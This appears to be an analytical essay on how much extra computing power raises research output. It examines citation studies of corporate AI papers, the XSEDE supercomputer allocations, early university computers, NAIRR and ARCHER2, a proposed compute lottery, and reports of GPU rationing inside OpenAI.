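|---|---|---:|---:|
| Field-weighted | Logarithm of citations plus one | 0.125 | 11% |
| Field-weighted | Poisson | 0.370 | 33% |
| Raw count | Logarithm of citations plus one | 0.194 | 17% |
| Raw count | Poisson | 0.447 | 40% |

In Yue's main estimates, roughly a tenth to a third of the gap therefore remains, and differences between researchers account for most of the rest. But the original gap is measured in raw citations, while the main estimates use field-weighted ones. An AI paper with 60 citations in a field that averages 20 and a medical paper with 30 in a field that averages 10 both have a field-weighted score of 3, although the AI paper has twice as many raw citations. Field weighting can therefore remove some of the gap that arises because companies work in heavily cited fields.

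The last row of the table is closer to the original comparison because it uses raw counts and gives highly cited papers their full weight. But the threefold gap comes from papers at leading AI conferences, while the same-researcher estimates also include journals and less selective conferences. The estimates also exclude papers with more than ten authors. Large company projects often have more authors than that, so the estimates could miss some of the work that uses the most compute.

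The original gap and the estimates in the table also define a corporate paper differently. An appendix to Yue's study indicates that the original gap is between papers with more than half of their affiliations at companies and all other papers. The estimates in the table compare a paper written entirely by company researchers with one that has no company involvement. When Yue used the one-half cutoff, the first estimate fell from 0.125 to 0.067. If the others fell in the same proportion, the remaining share would be about 6 to 22 percent instead of 11 to 40 percent.

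Most of the gap therefore seems to come from differences between researchers, but no estimate of the exact share is reliable. The rest of the gap does not directly measure the effect of compute, because Yue could not separate computing power from private data, engineers and access to new technical problems.

Two of Yue's other results are consistent with a role for compute. The gain was larger at companies that published more papers, which Yue used as a measure of their research resources. It was also larger among papers published after 2010, when deep learning made GPUs more useful. But companies that publish a lot also tend to have more engineers, data and public attention, all of which became more valuable in the same period.

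Papers with more than a quarter of their affiliations at companies supplied about 8 percent of all citations in the sample but about 37 percent of the estimated gain, so corporate papers may be especially relevant to other companies. Papers with less or no company involvement also cited corporate papers more, so company researchers citing one another cannot explain the whole gain.

### From a hardware gap to a citation gap

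Another estimate of the role of compute starts with the difference in hardware. Chen and colleagues found that papers with industry involvement reported about 85 percent more hardware capability than other papers on the same topic from the same conference and year. In the NeurIPS comparison by Besiroglu and colleagues, the industry advantage was about fivefold. The table applies the two citation coefficients from Chen and colleagues to these differences.

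| Industry's hardware advantage | Extra citations, logarithmic method | Extra citations, Poisson method | Share of Yue's original gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.85 times | 5% | 14% | 4–12% |
| 5 times | 13% | 40% | 11–30% |

For example, the Poisson estimate for a fivefold advantage is e^(0.4775 × log₁₀ 5) − 1, or about 40 percent. The natural logarithm of 1.40 is about 0.33, which is 30 percent of the 1.11 gap.

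The Poisson estimates, which give the range of 12 to 30 percent, are more suitable because the original gap compares average citations. This range is similar to what remains in Yue's same-researcher comparison, but the agreement could be a coincidence, since the studies cover different conferences and years. Most of the papers behind Yue's threefold gap also came out before the period Chen and colleagues studied, and the return to compute may have changed since.

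### Reasons the estimates could be too high

The clearest reason the citation gap may overstate the effect of compute is that better researchers tend to join well-equipped groups. Chen and colleagues tested for this by controlling for authors' past citations and experience, their institutions' citation records and the structure of the collaboration. In the same set of papers, the effect of a tenfold increase in capability fell from 3.13 to 2.74 percentile points, a drop of about one-eighth.

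Selection could still be strong even if the drop is small. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that the highly cited scholars most likely to move to industry are young. Their careers are short, so such controls have less information about them than about established professors. Yue's design avoids this problem by comparing people with themselves.

Even the same researcher may take different ideas to each employer. They might take a promising language model project to the company and a specialised medical project to the university. The language model paper could then receive more citations even without the company's help. Yue argues that researchers would take their better ideas to a company only if its resources improved those ideas. This is plausible but incomplete, since companies may also attract ideas on popular topics.

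As a partial test, Yue looked at papers written with people the researcher had worked with before, reasoning that these projects were less likely to involve a new choice of employer. The estimate fell from 0.125 to 0.108 when at least one co-author was a previous collaborator. When all of them were, it fell to 0.060 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample was also smaller, so it's hard to tell whether the true gain was lower or the estimate was less precise.

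Reverse causality can occur within a single project. A lab might test ten ideas on two GPUs each, then give 64 GPUs to the one that works best. The resulting paper reports 64 GPUs and attracts many citations, but the idea was already better than the other nine. The larger experiment may have strengthened the paper, but someone comparing published papers would attribute the whole difference in citations to compute.

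### Reasons the estimates could be too low

Random errors in reported hardware pull the estimated return toward zero, and a simple approximation gives the size of this effect:

measured slope = true slope × V ÷ (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true hardware and E is the variance of the errors, both in logarithms. If typical errors are half as large as typical differences in hardware, E is a quarter of V and the measured slope is 80 percent of the true one. A true gain of 6.7 percent from doubling the hardware would then be measured as about 5.3 percent, the lower estimate from Chen and colleagues.

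In the survey by Hao and colleagues, papers understated the number of GPUs more often than they overstated it, so the errors are not all random. Understating distorts the slope only when papers leave out different proportions of their GPUs. If every paper left out half, the slope would not change because the relative differences would stay the same.

Missing information about running time could bias the estimated return to compute in either direction. In an audit of 240 papers that reported GPUs, Chen and colleagues found that only 38 percent gave any information about how long experiments ran, how often the team repeated them or how much text they processed. Researchers with few GPUs may run them for longer to compensate. The gap in total compute would then be smaller than the gap in hardware, and the return to compute would be higher than estimated. If groups with large clusters are the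 ones that run them for longer, the estimate would be too high.

Controlling for topic can remove some of the effect researchers want to measure. Suppose a group that studies grammar gets a cluster and starts training language models. Its old papers averaged 20 citations, and its new ones average 42 in a field where 40 is typical. The cluster has more than doubled the group's citations, but a comparison within each topic shows a gain of only 5 percent.

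Leaving out the topic control would create the opposite error, because language model papers may receive more citations due to the topic's popularity, even when their authors needed few GPUs. Chen and colleagues controlled for topic in all their main comparisons, so their estimates mostly measure the effect of better hardware on citations within a topic. They capture little of what a group gains when compute lets it enter a new one.

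Controlling for where a paper appears raises a similar problem. When Yue adjusted for company and subject and compared papers only within the same journal or conference, the estimated gain fell to 0.057 and was no longer statistically significant. This control removes part of the benefit of company resources if they help researchers get into better conferences, but it corrects a bias if companies simply focus on prestigious ones.

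Studying only accepted papers can also make compute look less useful. If large experiments help a paper get accepted, a paper with little compute needs a better idea to get into the same conference. The accepted papers from compute-poor groups would then have unusually good ideas, which would narrow the citation gap. Some reviewers may partly correct for this. COLM, a conference on language models, asks its reviewers to consider that most researchers lack large-scale compute.

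Chen and colleagues also checked papers in Findings, a companion series for work outside the main conference programme. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a gain of 4.6 percentile points there, compared with 3.5 in the main conferences. The difference could easily be due to chance, so selection by the main conferences probably did not change the result much. The analysis still excludes papers that both tracks rejected.

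Yue's comparison could also understate the benefit of company resources if researchers use what they learn at a company in their university work. Company funding causes a similar problem. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that earlier studies identified company influence by authors' affiliations rather than direct funding, so a university paper that relied on a company's money or GPUs could count as free of corporate involvement. This would make the two groups look more alike.

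### Hardware beyond the range of the studies

Published papers contain few examples of the largest differences in compute. Even in 2025, only 11.7 percent of the language papers that stated a GPU count reported nine or more GPUs, and papers reporting more than 64 were rare throughout the period. The earlier estimate for OpenAI was about 440 H100-equivalents per researcher. Applying Chen and colleagues' results at that scale assumes that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same proportional gain.

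The gain from more compute could shrink once a group has enough hardware for all its useful experiments. It could also grow if some discoveries need very large training runs. Papers based on experiments with two or 20 GPUs are weak evidence about which is more likely, and the companies with the most compute often don't publish the work that would answer the question.

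## What happens when researchers are given more compute

Quasi-experiments give stronger evidence than citation comparisons, which can't fully separate the effect of compute from selection. Two quasi-experimental studies cover American universities, one on a supercomputer programme that ran until 2022 and the other on the first digital computers of the 1950s and 1960s. In both, researchers with more compute published more, but most of the research covered is in the natural sciences and engineering, not machine learning.

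### The XSEDE supercomputers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) spent $257 million between 2009 and 2022 on XSEDE, a network of American supercomputers. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) linked 711 XSEDE projects to the papers they produced, an average of 6.4 each. The most common fields were materials research, biophysics and materials engineering.

Applicants submitted a plan with timings from test runs. Reviewers then judged how much computing time the project needed, without knowing how much was available or what other applicants had requested. When the recommendations added up to more than the supply, XSEDE staff cut them with a formula:

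award = (1 − G) × (Rₙ + F × Rₒ) × size factor

Rₙ is the part of the recommended time that supports NSF-funded work, and Rₒ is the rest. F lowers the priority of work without NSF funding, and the size factor cuts large awards more than small ones. G is a general cut that rises with demand from other projects.

In a hypothetical case, reviewers recommend 1 million hours for a project, of which 600,000 support NSF-funded work. F is 0.75 and the size factor is 0.95. In a quiet quarter, when G is 0.05, the project gets about 812,000 hours, or 81 percent of the recommended amount. In a busy quarter, when G is 0.2, it gets 684,000 hours, or 68 percent. The project is the same in both quarters, so the difference in compute is unrelated to its quality.

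Boudou and McKeon compared projects in the same field that started in the same year, adjusting for the size of the recommendation and the share of NSF funding. Only 523 projects contributed to the main estimate, because the others had no suitable comparison project. The share of the recommendation that a project received was unrelated to its leader's seniority, type of university, earlier papers or citations, which supports the claim that the cuts were close to accidental.

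### The size of the effect

According to Boudou and McKeon, a project that received 10 percentage points more of its recommended compute published about 15 percent more papers. Their introduction calls this a 10 percent increase, which is different. For a project that received 60 percent of its recommended compute, a 10 percent increase would bring it to 66 percent, and a 10-point increase would bring it to 70 percent.

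The 15 percent figure also appears to be too high. The coefficient in their results is 0.902, which measures the change in the logarithm of papers when the share goes from zero to 100 percent. A ten-point increase in the share therefore means e^0.0902 − 1, or about 9 percent, more papers (95 percent confidence interval roughly 4 to 15 percent). The published figure seems to come from dividing the effect of the whole range, 146 percent, by ten, which overstates the effect of a small step because the model's gains compound.

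The correction lowers the elasticity. A project that goes from 90 to 100 percent of its recommendation gets 11 percent more compute. If it published 15 percent more papers, the elasticity would be ln 1.15 ÷ ln 1.11, or about 1.3, and output would grow faster than compute. The corrected figure gives an elasticity of about 0.86. Boudou and McKeon also estimated the elasticity directly, using the logarithm of the award instead of the share, and found 0.61.

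The table shows what each figure would imply if it held for a tenfold increase. The last row compares large projects with small ones that received the same share of their recommendations.

| Basis | Elasticity | Papers with ten times the compute |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published 15 percent gain, from 90 to 100 percent of need | 1.33 | 21 times as many |
| Corrected gain, same step | 0.86 | 7 times as many |
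| Direct estimate | 0.61 | 4 times as many |
| Large projects compared with small ones | 0.28 | 1.9 times as many |

Only the last row compares projects that differed tenfold in compute, and it is not a causal estimate, because large projects also differ from small ones in other ways. The other rows are extrapolations far beyond the data. XSEDE projects received between 30 and 100 percent of the compute reviewers thought they needed, so the largest possible difference was about threefold. A project given more than that would have had no planned experiments for the extra hours.

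The high elasticities near full allocation also come partly from the form of the model, which assigns the same proportional gain to every 10 percentage points. Going from 30 to 40 percent of the recommendation is a 33 percent increase in compute, but going from 90 to 100 percent is only an 11 percent increase. The elasticity therefore has to rise as a project approaches its full allocation, whether or not the last hours are more productive.

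A high return is plausible in this setting, though. XSEDE applicants already had a team, a research plan and working code, and most had a grant. XSEDE had cut only their compute, so a little more of it could put the other inputs to use. Applicants also had few alternatives, and several told Boudou and McKeon that their university's cluster was too small. A machine learning group that could rent GPUs or switch to a smaller model would probably lose less from a similar cut.

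Some bias may remain. Boudou and McKeon added each project's renewals to its first award, and new machines in 2021 allowed XSEDE to meet recommendations almost in full. A project that ran from 2018 into 2021 would tend to have a higher overall share and more papers because it lasted longer. Adjusting for total recommended compute removes some of this bias, but perhaps not all. Boudou and McKeon point to a possible bias in the other direction, since productive teams may have received larger recommendations, which the formula cut more.

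### Newer topics and fewer citations

Projects that received a larger share of their recommended compute also studied less popular topics and covered more topics per paper. When that share was ten percentage points higher, other XSEDE researchers used the project's topics about 6 percent less, on average. Boudou and McKeon suggest that researchers with more compute are freer to take risks.

The evidence that these projects moved to newer topics is weaker. The average age of their topics did not change significantly. A difference appeared only in the paper with the newest topics in each project, where the topics were about 0.4 years newer for every 10 points. (Boudou and McKeon write four years, but their coefficient of 4.2 years is for the whole range from zero to 100 percent.) Only the most exploratory paper in each project contained significantly more topics that were new to the researcher.

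Results about a project's most extreme paper are hard to interpret because projects with more compute published more papers. If citation ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the lowest rank among four papers is 20 on average, while the lowest among nine is 10. Publishing more papers can therefore lower the rank of a project's weakest paper even if compute has no effect on quality. The same problem affects comparisons of projects' newest or most exploratory papers.

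This is probably part of the reason for the reported fall in citations. Ten more points of compute was associated with about 6 percent fewer citations for each project's least-cited paper. Citations for the average and most-cited papers did not change significantly, and neither did journal quality. Extra compute therefore seems to have produced more papers of roughly the usual quality.

### The first university computers

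Aldighieri and Malpassi, in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, studied a much larger change in compute. They collected records of 2,200 computer installations at 184 American research universities between 1950 and 1970. Their study therefore didn't have to rely on university rank, unlike the study of universities after the 2012 deep learning shock.

Early computers were so expensive that similar universities often got them years apart. New York University acquired a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago got the same model in 1958, when the manufacturer donated one. Researchers could rarely use a computer at another university, so their access depended on where they worked.

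Aldighieri and Malpassi compared each university before and after its first computer. They also compared subfields within each university, because universities that bought computers may have been growing for other reasons. They searched papers from 1940 to 1944 for terms such as the names of mechanical calculators, and classed subfields with above-average use of these terms as "exposed" to the arrival of computers. They chose years before digital computers so that a subfield's later success could not affect how they classed it.

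A triple-difference design combines three comparisons: before and after, exposed and unexposed subjects, and universities with and without a computer. In the hypothetical example below, university A installs its first computer at the start of the decade and university B has none until later.

| | Papers at the start | Papers ten years later |
|---|---:|---:|
| A, exposed subjects | 100 | 180 |
| A, unexposed subjects | 100 | 150 |
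| B, exposed subjects | 100 | 126 |
| B, unexposed subjects | 100 | 120 |

Output in A's exposed subjects grew by 80 percent, but output in its unexposed subjects also grew by 50 percent, perhaps because the whole university had more money. Relative to the unexposed subjects, the exposed ones grew by a factor of 180 ÷ 150, or 1.20. At B, which had no computer, the same ratio was 126 ÷ 120, or 1.05. Dividing 1.20 by 1.05 gives 1.14, so the estimated effect of the computer is 14 percent more papers in exposed subjects relative to unexposed ones.

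In the physical sciences, the estimated gains were about 15 percent in papers ten years after installation and about 22 percent in citations per paper. In the social sciences, the gains were about 10 percent in papers and 32 percent in citations per paper. Before the computers arrived, exposed and unexposed subjects had almost the same citation rates. There was no clear effect in the life and health sciences, where early use of calculation poorly predicted who later used computers.

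These estimates leave out any benefit that exposed and unexposed subjects shared. To include it, Aldighieri and Malpassi estimated the effect separately for each subfield, comparing universities that had computers with those that did not yet have one. In subfields that had relied heavily on calculation (the 90th percentile), papers rose by about 31 percent and citations per paper by 51 percent. In subfields that had relied on it little (the 10th percentile), the gains were 17 and 24 percent. This comparison is less reliable because it does not control for university-wide changes such as a rise in funding. But such a rise would not easily explain why the gains were larger in subfields that had relied more on calculation.

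The main remaining doubt is about funding for particular subjects. If the government gave extra money to physics at the universities that were getting computers, physics would have grown there anyway. Aldighieri and Malpassi reduced this problem by comparing subjects within the same broad area, but could not rule it out.

### Ideas that were waiting for compute

Early computers seem to have been valuable because scientists already had problems for them to solve. Lewis Fry Richardson described how to forecast the weather by calculation in 1922, but nobody could do it at a useful scale until 1950, when researchers used a digital computer. Papers that used computers also tended to cite older, long-neglected work. The gains might have taken longer if researchers had first needed to think of problems that suited the machines.

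Selection into computer use was strong even then. Researchers who used computers had 4.3 times as many career citations as others with the same number of papers, after adjusting for university, subject and generation. When Aldighieri and Malpassi compared papers by the same researcher, those that mentioned computers had only about 20 percent more citations. A simple comparison of users and non-users would therefore have greatly exaggerated how much computers helped research.

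The return per unit of compute was also small. ENIAC, completed in 1946, was about 1,000 times as fast as earlier mechanical machines. If a first computer increased a university's computing power by that much, the 31 percent gain in papers implies an elasticity of ln 1.31 ÷ ln 1,000, or about 0.04. Total citations in the same subfields roughly doubled, which implies an elasticity of about 0.10. Both figures are rough, since computers also became much faster over the following decade.

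The direct XSEDE estimate of 0.61 is about 15 times the figure for papers, but the two are compatible. XSEDE projects lacked a specific amount of compute that they were ready to use. The early computers gave entire universities far more compute than they had before, and after ten years only about a tenth of papers mentioned using a computer. The return to compute can therefore be high for a project that has slightly less than it needs and low for a university that suddenly has a thousand times as much as before.

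### Fields that gained from local supercomputers

*Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) compared the technical efficiency of departments at universities with and without their own supercomputers. Technical efficiency is how much a department produces compared with the most that others achieve with similar inputs. Departments at universities with supercomputers were more efficient in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science, economics or English. The results for biology were mixed.

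The gains in chemistry and physics fit the other evidence, since both fields use large simulations, but the gain in history does not, because few historians needed a supercomputer. Universities with supercomputers may also have been better funded or better run, which could explain the gain in history and some of the gains in other fields.

The lack of a gain in computer science is also weak evidence about machine learning today. The study came out in 2014, when deep learning on GPUs was only beginning to spread, and many computer scientists would have had little use for a supercomputer built for physics simulations.

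### The National AI Research Resource

Several public programmes now provide compute for AI research. The largest American one is NAIRR, which NSF launched as a two-year pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on government and university supercomputers, along with cloud credits, datasets and models from companies.

In 2024, CSET estimated that NAIRR's first six computing systems had a combined peak speed equal to about 5,000 H100s, but AI projects could use them only part of the time. The time already promised to projects came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a year of work for 135 H100s at the speed CSET assumed. By the middle estimate given earlier, a single OpenAI researcher had about 440 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

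CSET's total is now out of date because Summit, a supercomputer in Tennessee that provided 87.5 percent of the capacity, was due to close in October 2024. Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, still gave the old total in its September 2026 article *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. The article also reported that some teams can now use thousands of GB200 GPUs through a partnership with another NSF facility, so the largest projects may have far more compute than at first.

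NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by early 2026, according to NSF, and more than 800 projects by September. The pilot was due to end in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), but NSF has since made the programme permanent. NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a national operations centre (SDSC, 2026). The money pays for coordination, training and user support but, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, not for research or new hardware.

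These figures show that many researchers want compute, but they don't measure how much more researchers produced with it. One NAIRR team at Cornell University built KnotGym, a simulated environment that tests whether AI models can tie and untie knots, and presented it at NeurIPS. To count KnotGym as a result of NAIRR, NSF would need to know what the team would have done without the programme. It might have built the same environment with its own GPUs, tested fewer models or worked on something else. NSF says the programme enabled work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue", but this is a judgement that isn't based on a comparison with similar teams that didn't receive NAIRR compute.

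### Cloud credits from companies

Companies provide much of NAIRR's support. UIDP, an American organisation that promotes university-company partnerships, put their contributions at about $80 million a year, compared with $30 million from NSF for the pilot. These contributions include credits for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which researchers receive through a service called CloudBank (SDSC, 2024).

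The dollar value of a credit can overstate how much compute it provides. In the prices that Khandelwal and colleagues collected, reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years cost more than three times as much as buying them. If a company values its credits at such prices, $1 million in credits provides about as much hardware as $300,000 spent on machines, excluding electricity and staff costs.

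Compute is easier to compare when it is reported as hours on a named chip. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, the cloud company Voltage Park said it was giving NAIRR researchers one million H100-hours. That is enough to run 114 H100s for a year, and would cost about $1.5 million at $1.50 an hour. It is nearly as much compute as CSET estimates NAIRR had promised to all projects by mid-2024. But the number of hours, like the number of teams, doesn't measure what the research produced.

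### Britain's national supercomputer

The UK's counterpart to NAIRR is its AI Research Resource. An evaluation of an older type of British programme shows how hard it is to value public compute. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025) assesses the national supercomputer that British scientists use mainly for simulations. The public body that funds ARCHER2 commissioned the evaluation from London Economics, a consultancy.

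Herr identified more than 2,100 papers that used ARCHER2 and estimated that the machine would return £8.30 for every £1 of public money, with a range of £4.60 to £24.10. Spillovers, meaning gains to the wider economy from academic research, make up 87 percent of the benefits and are estimated rather than measured. If they were half as large, the return would fall to about £4.70.

The estimate also combines the return on compute with the return on salaries and other research spending. About 80 percent of the £512 million cost was research grants to the people who used ARCHER2, and only £100 million was for the supercomputer.

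Herr came closer to measuring the marginal return by comparing ARCHER2 with its less powerful predecessor. Each extra pound returned an estimated £9.50, compared with £6.70 for each pound spent on keeping the old machine. If these estimates are right, returns rose as compute increased. But the comparison depends on assumptions about what British scientists would have produced with the old machine, which nobody observed.

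### An allocation lottery

A lottery could measure the return to compute much more directly. In the ideal experiment Boudou and McKeon describe, each researcher would get a random number of computing hours, up to what the project needs. Since chance alone would decide who got more, researchers with more and less compute would be similar in talent, topic and past success, so later differences in their output would come from the compute.

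A programme with too little compute for all its projects could start by assigning cuts at random. Reviewers would decide how much each project needs, as they did at XSEDE, and then a random half of the projects would get the full amount while the rest would get 50 percent. If the two halves needed similar amounts, this would use no more compute than cutting every project by a quarter. Such shortages are likely to continue, since the number of researchers who need national computing systems and the cost of hardware are both growing faster than public investment, according to the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*.

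Random cuts would show what a project loses when it gets half the compute it needs, but not what happens when a group gets ten or a hundred times as much, which is closer to the gap between universities and companies. To measure the effect of such large increases, the programme would need to assign very different amounts at random and let researchers design their projects after learning how much they will get. Otherwise, the winners would have plans too small for their awards.

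The lottery would also need enough teams. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, the number of teams in each group has to be about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ d²

Chen and colleagues found that having ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of 3.52 percentile points in citation rank. Percentile ranks have a variance of about 833, so a study comparing teams whose compute differs tenfold would need about 1,050 teams in each group, or 2,100 in total, to detect an effect of that size if each team writes one paper. NAIRR has supported only about 800 projects since it began. If a hundredfold difference in compute doubled the effect to about 7 points, the study would need only about 264 teams in each group.

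A lottery could give 264 teams 1,000 H100-hours each and another 264 teams 100,000 each. At $1.50 an hour, it would cost about $40 million, half of what companies reportedly contribute to NAIRR each year. Teams in a third group could each receive $150,000 in cash, the price of 100,000 hours, to spend as they liked. Comparing the cash group with the compute-rich group would test whether people or data were scarcer than compute, whereas surveys can only collect opinions on the question.

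NAIRR already has some of the necessary procedures. It decides on requests in monthly rounds and sets no upper limit on how much compute researchers can ask for, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Recipients have to submit two short updates and a final report, and the programme expects them to publish their results (*NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*). Researchers who lose the draw would have no such duties, so the organisers should search public databases for both groups' papers, code and models. Relying on recipients' reports would make compute look more productive than it was.

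Some losers would find compute elsewhere, so the organisers would need to record all the compute each team used, including paid queries to companies' models. Boudou and McKeon cite an earlier study of grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which found only a small effect on publications, partly because unsuccessful applicants could get other funding. Some winners would leave part of their award unused. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* raises the question of whether researchers at less wealthy institutions know how to use national systems. Offering training to a random half of the winners would show how much of the return depends on training.

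Reviewers might object to allocating compute by lottery because good proposals could lose by chance. A funder could instead support the best proposals as usual, reject the weakest, and hold the lottery only among the rest. This would be easier to defend, but it would measure the benefit of extra compute only for middling proposals. The best proposals might benefit more, or might succeed without it.

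The organisers would also have to decide how long the losers should wait for compute. A one-year wait would fit NAIRR's full research awards, which last about 12 months, but it would mostly show whether compute makes research faster, because papers take time to write and citations take longer to arrive. A wait of three to five years would better test whether compute leads to different discoveries, though few academics with a doctoral student waiting to start would accept it.

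## Whether compute is scarce inside the largest AI labs

The XSEDE projects gained a lot from extra compute because they had less than their planned experiments needed. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to benefit from extra compute, even though an average OpenAI researcher already has hundreds of H100-equivalents. Reports from inside both labs describe people competing for GPUs and managers refusing requests, which suggests that researchers still lack the compute to test every idea worth testing. It is much harder to tell how much they would gain from more.

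### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. The estimate relies on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so its figures for the last quarter were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for other research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion. If OpenAI used three years, total research and development compute would be $6 billion.

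Only about $500 million, or a tenth, of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, models that OpenAI never released, and synthetic data (training examples generated by a model). GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive released model to train. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute.

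The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two companies with OpenAI.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
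| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, but this figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments used to develop them.

These shares measure spending, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run, because experimental jobs fail more often and GPUs sit idle between them. If final runs reached 40 percent utilization and everything else reached 20 percent, final runs with 10 percent of the spending would perform about 18 percent of the operations, so most of the compute would still go to other research.

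OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs, which suggests that its managers still expected experiments to be useful. If it had run out of useful experiments, it could have put more of this money into larger final runs or spent less. But total spending doesn't measure how much the last experiment added.

### How OpenAI divides its GPUs

OpenAI reviews each team's compute budget every quarter, according to Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Between reviews, researchers can request extra GPUs, called "flex" compute, for new projects. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a later Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, says that researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", as they do at other large technology companies.

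Research also competes with customers for chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk quotes Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, as saying that leading AI companies have an "ongoing internal competition for compute resources". An unnamed commenter disagreed, writing that each research team has a fixed budget and always queues enough experiments to use nearly all of it. According to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, which suggests it does some balancing between research and customers from hour to hour. Even if budgets are fixed, research and customers compete when a company sets them.

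Full queues are weak evidence of a high return to compute. Researchers don't pay for the GPUs they use at work, so they have reason to ask for more whenever more would help at all. Suppose a team with 400 GPUs gets 10 useful results a year. It should request another 400 whether they would raise the total to 11 or to 18. The elasticity of results with respect to compute is about 0.14 in the first case and 0.85 in the second, but an outsider would see the same request in both cases, and perhaps the same refusal.

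### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI created its Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to that amount, and that leaders repeatedly refused its requests for GPUs, including flex compute. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

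The company never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. One source said the figure could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year.

OpenAI had an estimated 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, probably more than it had in July. Twenty percent of that is about 20,600, or about 824 for each of the team's roughly 25 members. Five percent is about 5,150, or about 206 each. Across all uses, OpenAI had an average of about 134 per employee. The team could therefore have received far less than OpenAI promised and still had much more compute than almost any university group.

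In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. A source told Kahn that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Nobody can tell how much those ideas would have produced, so the case is better evidence of a broken promise than evidence that more compute would have greatly increased the team's output.

Kahn's reporting also suggests that influence affects who gets GPUs. His sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for the team's share. Five of them said the team's access worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If influence matters, some teams may lack GPUs for good experiments while others use theirs on weaker ones. Such a lab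 could produce more by moving GPUs between teams, without buying more.

### Departures over resources

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that several senior employees had left as a result. The newspaper interviewed ten current and former employees. People close to OpenAI said it often refused requests for compute from researchers working on other subjects, or gave them too little to validate their research. Teams working on the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E also felt neglected.

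The Irish Times names three people who left OpenAI over the change in strategy, but only one of the cases clearly involved compute. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it had learned before. People close to Tworek said OpenAI's leaders refused requests for more compute and staff. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly disagreed with Tworek's approach and considered the existing language model design more promising. Of the other two, Andrea Vallone reportedly faced an "impossible" task in protecting the mental health of ChatGPT users, and Tom Cunningham suggested that economic research at the company was becoming less impartial.

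OpenAI's dispute with Tworek was partly about the value of a scientific idea, but a lab with plenty of spare compute could have tested the idea even if its chief scientist doubted it. OpenAI's leaders refused, which suggests they thought the compute and staff would be more useful elsewhere.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' description, saying that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that researchers had proposed themselves. The two accounts could both be accurate, because Chen did not say how much compute a typical project received or whether research on language models counted as foundational. If 300 small projects shared 1 percent of the roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI may have used for R&D at the end of 2025, each would have about 29.

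Twenty-nine H100s would be a large allocation at most universities, but experiments run on them might not persuade a company to change how it trains its main models. Moonshot found serious problems with the Muon optimizer only when it trained larger models than Muon's inventors had. Researchers at a leading lab may similarly have to test a method on a fairly large model before anyone will adopt it. The smallest convincing experiment gets larger as the lab's best models do, which is one way researchers could run short of compute even while their lab's total is growing quickly.

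### More experiments per researcher

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers who were actively running experiments ran more per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. OpenAI says the increase is correlated with growing use of Codex, its coding agent, but that its available compute had also grown significantly.

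In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents did the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday by a person.

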